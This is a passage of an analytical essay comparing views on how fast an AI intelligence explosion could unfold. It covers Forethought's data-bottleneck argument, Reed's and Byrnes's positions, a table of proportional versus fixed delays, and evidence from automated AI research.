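Loosemore and Goertzel put human-scale knowledge first by definition. Their first real AI must have a broad set of intellectual abilities and be able to compete with the best human minds, and they start timing the intelligence explosion only after the AI has been educated.

They do imagine an AI being educated during the explosion, but their example is an easy one. They suggest that in a world a thousand times beyond human level, an AI scientist could go from high-school physics to inventing relativity in a day. Einstein took nine years, from leaving school in 1896 to publishing special relativity in 1905. A thousandth of that is a little over three days, so their figure is roughly right if all of that time was reading and thinking, which it could be because other people had already done the experiments Einstein needed.

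If the first machine needed 20 years of education and then two years to become superhuman, Loosemore and Goertzel would say the explosion took two years. Someone counting from when the machine was switched on would say 22. Both would be right, but only the longer count includes all the time a real-time learner would have had.

### Forethought's three phases

Forethought makes the most detailed case for research first in its essay of September 2026 on data bottlenecks. It expects three phases, which would partly overlap:

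1. *Scaling.* Developers continue to train larger models on more data until AI matches humans at AI research.
2. *Software intelligence explosion.* Inside a data centre, AI improves very quickly at AI research, and perhaps much more slowly at unrelated work.
3. *Broad deployment.* AI becomes expert in thousands of particular jobs by learning from data about each one.

The explosion starts at about the point Forethought calls parity. Forethought defines parity using a year's worth of progress at the pace of 2020 to 2025. A company has reached parity when its AIs alone could make that much progress as fast as its human researchers alone could without any AI developed after 2020. The AIs don't have to resemble human researchers. Forethought expects them to be faster, better read and far more numerous, but to need much more data to learn anything new.

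Forethought guesses that humans and AIs together might do ten times as much useful thinking as humans alone, because each makes up for the other's weaknesses. It assumes that thinking and computing contribute about equally to software progress. On that assumption, ten times the thinking would make software progress about three times as fast (the square root of ten) and AI progress overall about twice as fast. Forethought calls these numbers very rough.

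Forethought is much less confident about the first phase than about the other two. AI companies have plenty of code to train on but little data that shows research taste, meaning good judgement about which experiments are worth running. If training on one research task continues to help only a little with others, companies may have to build exercises for most parts of the job, which could cause significant delay. Like Loosemore and Goertzel, Forethought makes its boldest claims about what happens after an AI has learned to do research.

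Forethought does not expect the explosion to need ever more data once it starts. Software progress means getting the same ability from less computation and data, and researchers can reuse the same data across experiments. AIs working at an AI company can also observe the job they are trying to learn, study their failures and design exercises to correct them. Forethought still expects two things to slow them down.

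The first is what it calls the *paradigm tax*. Today's models understand the Transformer because people have written so much about it, and no such writing would exist for an equally important method that AI invented. A model that matched human researchers at using existing methods could therefore fall behind them at using the new one. Writing a paper about the new method would not help much, because a model that learns slowly needs examples of an idea in many contexts. The AI would have to produce those examples itself, and models often learn less from machine-made text than from human writing.

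Humans face this kind of disadvantage too, since nobody has ten years of experience with a technique that is a month old. Forethought expects AI eventually to become much better than people at mastering new methods, because thousands of copies could practise at once. It doesn't expect this to happen until late in the explosion.

The second is getting past the limit of human-quality data, where hiring better experts no longer helps and AI has to use scarce computing power to make better examples itself. Forethought expects this to slow progress but not stop it. It also suspects the effect may be small, because the data in many areas has been approaching this limit for some time and software progress may not have slowed there.

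Forethought would be surprised if these problems made the explosion take more than twice as long. It guesses that AI would then learn most work in competitive industries within a year. This guess depends on the earlier claims that learning methods developed on digital tasks also work in the physical world and that a thousand workers per job could quickly record what they do.

It also depends on firms agreeing to sell their data, and Forethought describes how they could fail to agree even if everyone stood to gain. Suppose three firms, Bread Corp, Butter Corp and Cheese Corp, each earn $1 a year from sandwiches. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry's yearly profit rises from $3 to $9. If only two sell, it rises to $5, and the firm that held out can take $4 of that because everyone else needs what it has. When all three sell, at least one of them gets $3 or less, so that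 firm would rather hold out for $4. The other two would then share $1, less than the $2 they started with, so they would not sell either. Forethought is not sure how realistic this is. If it happened often, the year could stretch considerably.

A newly qualified surgeon has not seen any of her own five-year results, so she relies on what others have recorded. A machine with the same records could therefore do a new surgeon's work without waiting for its own results, even though a year seems too short to learn how an implant fares after five. Waiting would matter when the machine tried to do better than the records allowed.

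### Whether a handicap stops acceleration

Forethought's central claim is that data problems would lengthen the explosion without preventing it from accelerating, because they make each step harder by about the same proportion. Suppose AI would otherwise take four months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If data problems made each step take 50% longer, the steps would take six months and one and a half months, so the second would still take a quarter as long as the first. A machine that began learning nursing in real time at the start would have seven and a half months of experience when superintelligence arrived, compared with five months without the data problems.

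To test the claim on a longer series, suppose the first step takes 12 months and each later step takes three-quarters as long as the one before. The table compares making every step 50% longer with adding a fixed six-month wait to every step.

| Length in months | No handicap | 50% longer | Six months added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 12 | 18 | 18 |
| Step 2 | 9 | 13.5 | 15 |
| Step 3 | 6.75 | 10.1 | 12.75 |
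| Step 10 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 6.9 |
| First ten steps together | 45.3 | 67.9 | 105.3 |
| All steps, however many | 48 | 72 | no limit |

Forethought is right about the proportional handicap. The steps shrink as fast as before, and the total time grows only from 48 months to 72. With the fixed wait, progress also accelerates at first, but every step takes at least six months, so the pace levels off at just under two steps a year.

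It therefore matters which sort of delay the data problems cause. Most of the paradigm tax consists of thinking and writing, which an AI does faster as it improves, so that delay is roughly proportional. A trial among customers takes as long for a better AI as for a worse one. Training runs fall somewhere in between. The stock of computers hardly grows during a software intelligence explosion, so the runs get shorter only if AI finds ways to train with less computation. Forethought thinks companies would probably need to do this for the explosion to become very fast.

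Forethought's example leaves little room for fixed waits. Its two steps take four months and one month, or five in total. If that total doubled to ten months, each step could include a wait of two and a half months. With six-month waits, the steps would take ten months and seven months, or 17 in total.

Even a proportional handicap stops acceleration if it grows quickly enough. If the steps in the table took 1.5, 2 and 2.67 times as long as they otherwise would, each would take 18 months. Forethought assumes a constant handicap because no new method comes with a body of human writing about it. But a method that builds on three other unfamiliar methods may be harder to learn than the first was, although AIs would by then have written a good deal about those three. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

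Progress can speed up even if improvements become harder to find. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) cites Bloom and colleagues' finding that research effort has risen and research productivity has fallen across many industries. If the next improvement needs twice as much work but three times as much labour is available, it arrives in two-thirds of the time, provided the labour can work in parallel.

Forethought considers a shortage of computing power a greater threat than a shortage of data. In its models, *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, and its effort grows in proportion to software efficiency, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last. Progress therefore accelerates when *r* is above 1. If each step in the table is one doubling, the first column corresponds to an *r* of about 1.7.

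However, some software improvements work better in larger training runs, and training runs could not keep growing during an explosion on a fixed stock of computers. Forethought says that software progress might then be half as fast, which would halve *r*. With an *r* of about 0.85, the steps would take 12, 13.5 and 15.2 months, and keep getting longer. Forethought accepts that this "could very plausibly block" the explosion, and the title of its paper claims only that data bottlenecks won't.

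### Whether research skill needs experience too

Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, doubts the research-first view's assumption that AI can learn to do research without first learning much else. In *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, published on the AI news site Transformer, he argues that AI research consists of many skills that people learn from real experience, such as designing experiments, coordinating dozens of projects and running enormous computing clusters. Much of the necessary knowledge exists only in people's heads, and some depends on studies nobody has done yet.

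Reed considers what would happen if every employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, wore a camera, described their work aloud and answered the AI's questions. He suspects that developers would need months of recordings, that their first attempt would fail, and that they would then have to learn how to use this new kind of data. Small delays like these could add several years to takeoff.

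Making chips is not part of a software intelligence explosion, so this example is weak evidence about Forethought's second phase. AI companies also have a head start on recording AI research, because the researchers work for them. But Reed's delays are mostly calendar time spent on successive attempts. If some of them recurred at each step, they would act like the fixed wait in the table, which reduces acceleration far more than a proportional handicap does.

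Peter McIntyre, who runs a company that builds training exercises for AI laboratories, told Transformer that his company now needs people who are very good at attacking models to help train them to resist malicious instructions, and that few such people exist. He says companies that try to go too fast produce "slop". He sells exercises made with expert help, so he has some interest in stressing the need for experts, though he accepts that the need may eventually change.

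A reader of Forethought's essay argues that an AI may need roughly human sample efficiency before an explosion can accelerate at all. As AI research changes, researchers have to keep updating their research taste, or sense of which experiments are promising, and they have only a few recent results to learn from. Forethought answers a similar objection by saying that humans would continue to do the parts of research with little data, and that without them AI could get by through constant checking and its strengths in other areas.

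If the reader is right, the research-first and breadth-first views differ less. An AI that could learn research taste from a few results could presumably also learn accounting from a few months in an office. It would still need those months, but it could get them during the explosion.

### Whether superhuman research leads to everything else

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed grants that AI may automate AI research but argues that superhuman ability in other fields would not quickly follow. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Reed expects an isolated data centre of brilliant AIs to keep improving on its own tests without getting much better at anything outside them.

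He argues that AI gets good at tasks it can practise, but that for most tasks AI companies have only commentary. He compares this to training AlphaZero on books about chess instead of games. He also asks how well AI would write code today if the internet had never existed. He guesses that reaching the present level would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and thinks most other work is still where coding would be without the internet.

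Reed says that better sample efficiency would not solve this, because a learner that needs a thousand times less data still learns nothing if it has no data. That is true, but a human apprentice also starts with no experience of the job. An AI that learned as efficiently as the apprentice would have the same problem only until somebody let it start work. So the argument shows that the AI needs access to the job, but not whether it would then take a week or ten years to learn it.

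Reed also doubts that simulations could replace that access. The AIs would have to judge whether they were improving at a skill they did not yet understand. Even in programming, he reports, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known coding test. For many tasks, the necessary information does not exist until people act. A company does not know whether customers will buy a new product until it goes on sale, and the customers may not know either. As another example, Reed says he spends weeks planning his strategy for each game of Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours to play, but the game stops matching his plans within about five minutes.

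This applies least to AI research, where an AI company can try out an idea on real models. It applies more to the goal of that research, a learning method that is good in general. The AIs need varied problems to test such a method, because one that looks excellent on code and mathematics may be poor at running a restaurant. Forethought expects tests on very different digital tasks, with a few real-world ones, to expose such weaknesses. Reed thinks a data centre cut off from the economy would not have good enough problems.

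Reed calls his own claims bombastic, and some of them depend on the fact that he hasn't seen evidence that training on one task helps much with others. GPT-6 Astra's scores on unfamiliar games, published four months after his essay, are evidence somewhat against him. But the games respond immediately and have definite goals, so they are not much like his examples of negotiating or closing an investment deal.

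If he is right, AI companies would need to deploy their models throughout the economy and persuade customers to share what happens there. If customers refused, the companies would have to enter each industry themselves, perhaps by building factories and equipping the workers with cameras. Superhuman AI would then arrive gradually and in public, and organizations with good records of their own work would have considerable bargaining power.

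In practice, the two sides disagree mostly about time. According to Transformer, both accept that broadly capable AI will need new discoveries, and that the world would still have to wait for slow experiments afterwards. For example, an AI might need sixty years to find out which medicines slow ageing. People who expect a fast explosion think AI could begin to transform the world within months of automating its own research, while the sceptics think it could take five years, twenty or longer.

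### Superhuman learning first

Steven Byrnes expects a sudden takeoff for different reasons. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he predicts that language models will never reach superintelligence and that somebody will eventually discover a very different kind of AI that learns more like a brain. Once this AI could do anything impressive, he thinks, making it superintelligent would take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research. He puts the corresponding estimate in *AI 2027* at millions. He expects the transition to take at most two calendar years, and possibly less than a week if it happens within a single training run.

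His main reason is that he thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core, which the human brain has and language models lack. Once somebody found that core, little work would remain. He adds that language models get their abilities by imitating human text, which brings them quickly to about the level of existing knowledge but makes further progress harder. A brainlike AI would have to develop its own understanding, as AlphaZero did in chess. Reaching human level that way is difficult, but a program that can do it would need little extra research to go further.

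Byrnes therefore does not expect AI research to be the first skill to become superhuman. He thinks an AI would get that good at research through a general ability to figure things out, which would work equally well in other fields. Such an AI would still have things to learn. If it were asked about cryptocurrency and knew nothing about it, it would spend a day reading and trying out code, equivalent at its speed to months or years of study, and would then know more than any human expert. On this view, superhuman learning ability comes first, and the AI uses it to acquire human-scale knowledge as needed.

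That works well for cryptocurrency, because the machine can read about it and run the programs. If the same AI had to care for patients recovering from an operation, after a day it would know the literature extremely well but have only one day's experience of those patients.

Byrnes also expects the AI to develop from its first moment to the level of a human adult in perhaps a couple of weeks, because its training would need little computation and developers could run much of it in parallel. Fitting twenty years into two weeks is a speed-up of about 520 times. Any waits that had to happen one after another would also have to fit into those two weeks, but a builder waits four weeks to test a single batch of concrete. The estimate is therefore plausible only if the AI can learn nearly everything about slow processes from records and simulations, or if it can reach an adult level without that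 knowledge.

Byrnes reasonably challenges people who expect a gradual takeoff to name an obstacle that would let an AI become impressive but keep it below superintelligence for years. He cannot think of one. Having to gather experience at the pace of the real world would be such an obstacle in nursing or management, but a much weaker one in mathematics or software. It might therefore limit what the first superhuman AI could do without delaying its arrival. Byrnes's case depends mostly on whether there is a simple and powerful method of learning still to be found. The brain is evidence that some such method exists, although people who use it take twenty years to grow up, but it is little evidence of how soon anyone will find it.

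### Evidence from automated AI research

Byrnes's prediction is hard to check in advance because he expects the new kind of AI to look unimpressive until shortly before it becomes superintelligent. The research-first view is easier to test because it predicts that AI will do a growing share of AI research and speed it up.

The first part is happening at Anthropic, by its own account. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the figures call for caution, but the change is large.

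Claude's share of the work is not enough to work out how much faster the work gets done. If Claude did its 26% instantly, people did the other 74% as slowly as before, and the tasks had to be done one after another, the whole would finish only 1.35 times as fast. For the pace to double, Claude would have to do half of the work. Claude presumably also helps with tasks that people lead, so the true gain could be greater. It could also be smaller, if the tasks Claude leads were not the ones holding projects up. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that greater AI participation in research does not by itself demonstrate sustained self-improvement, in which the gains from each round help to produce the next.

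In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents based on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, without giving them much help. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome. This is what we would expect if AI had learned to write research code from abundant examples but had not yet learned research taste from scarce ones. However, the evidence is only two cases, and the companies have since released stronger models.

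A better test would follow several generations of models. *From Grind to Grasp* calls it positive *recursive gain* when a system helps build a successor that is better at making improvements, so that the successor needs less effort for the same advance or gets further on the same resources. Self-improvement in the full sense requires these gains to continue across a sequence of systems. A single better model would not show this, because people may have done the difficult part or the company may have bought more computers.

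*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates how close AI is to this point. It models AI progress as a set of feedback loops, each with a strength that depends on the *elasticities* along it. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another changes by 1%. As an invented example, suppose 10% better AI leads to 5% more research, an elasticity of 0.5, and 10% more research leads to 12% better AI, an elasticity of 1.2. The product is 0.6, so a 10% improvement in AI leads to a further 6% improvement, then 3.6%, and the gains shrink towards zero. In this simple case, improvements sustain themselves only if the product is at least 1.

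Their rough calculation from existing data suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger. This counts against the idea that an explosion had already begun by September 2026, but it doesn't rule out one starting soon.

Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish between narrow and broad capabilities, because AI could improve on AI research benchmarks without improving at other valuable work. A laboratory's research loop would then strengthen from month to month while its models remained about as good as before at running a hospital ward. The laboratory would have to measure both kinds of capability to tell whether this was happening.
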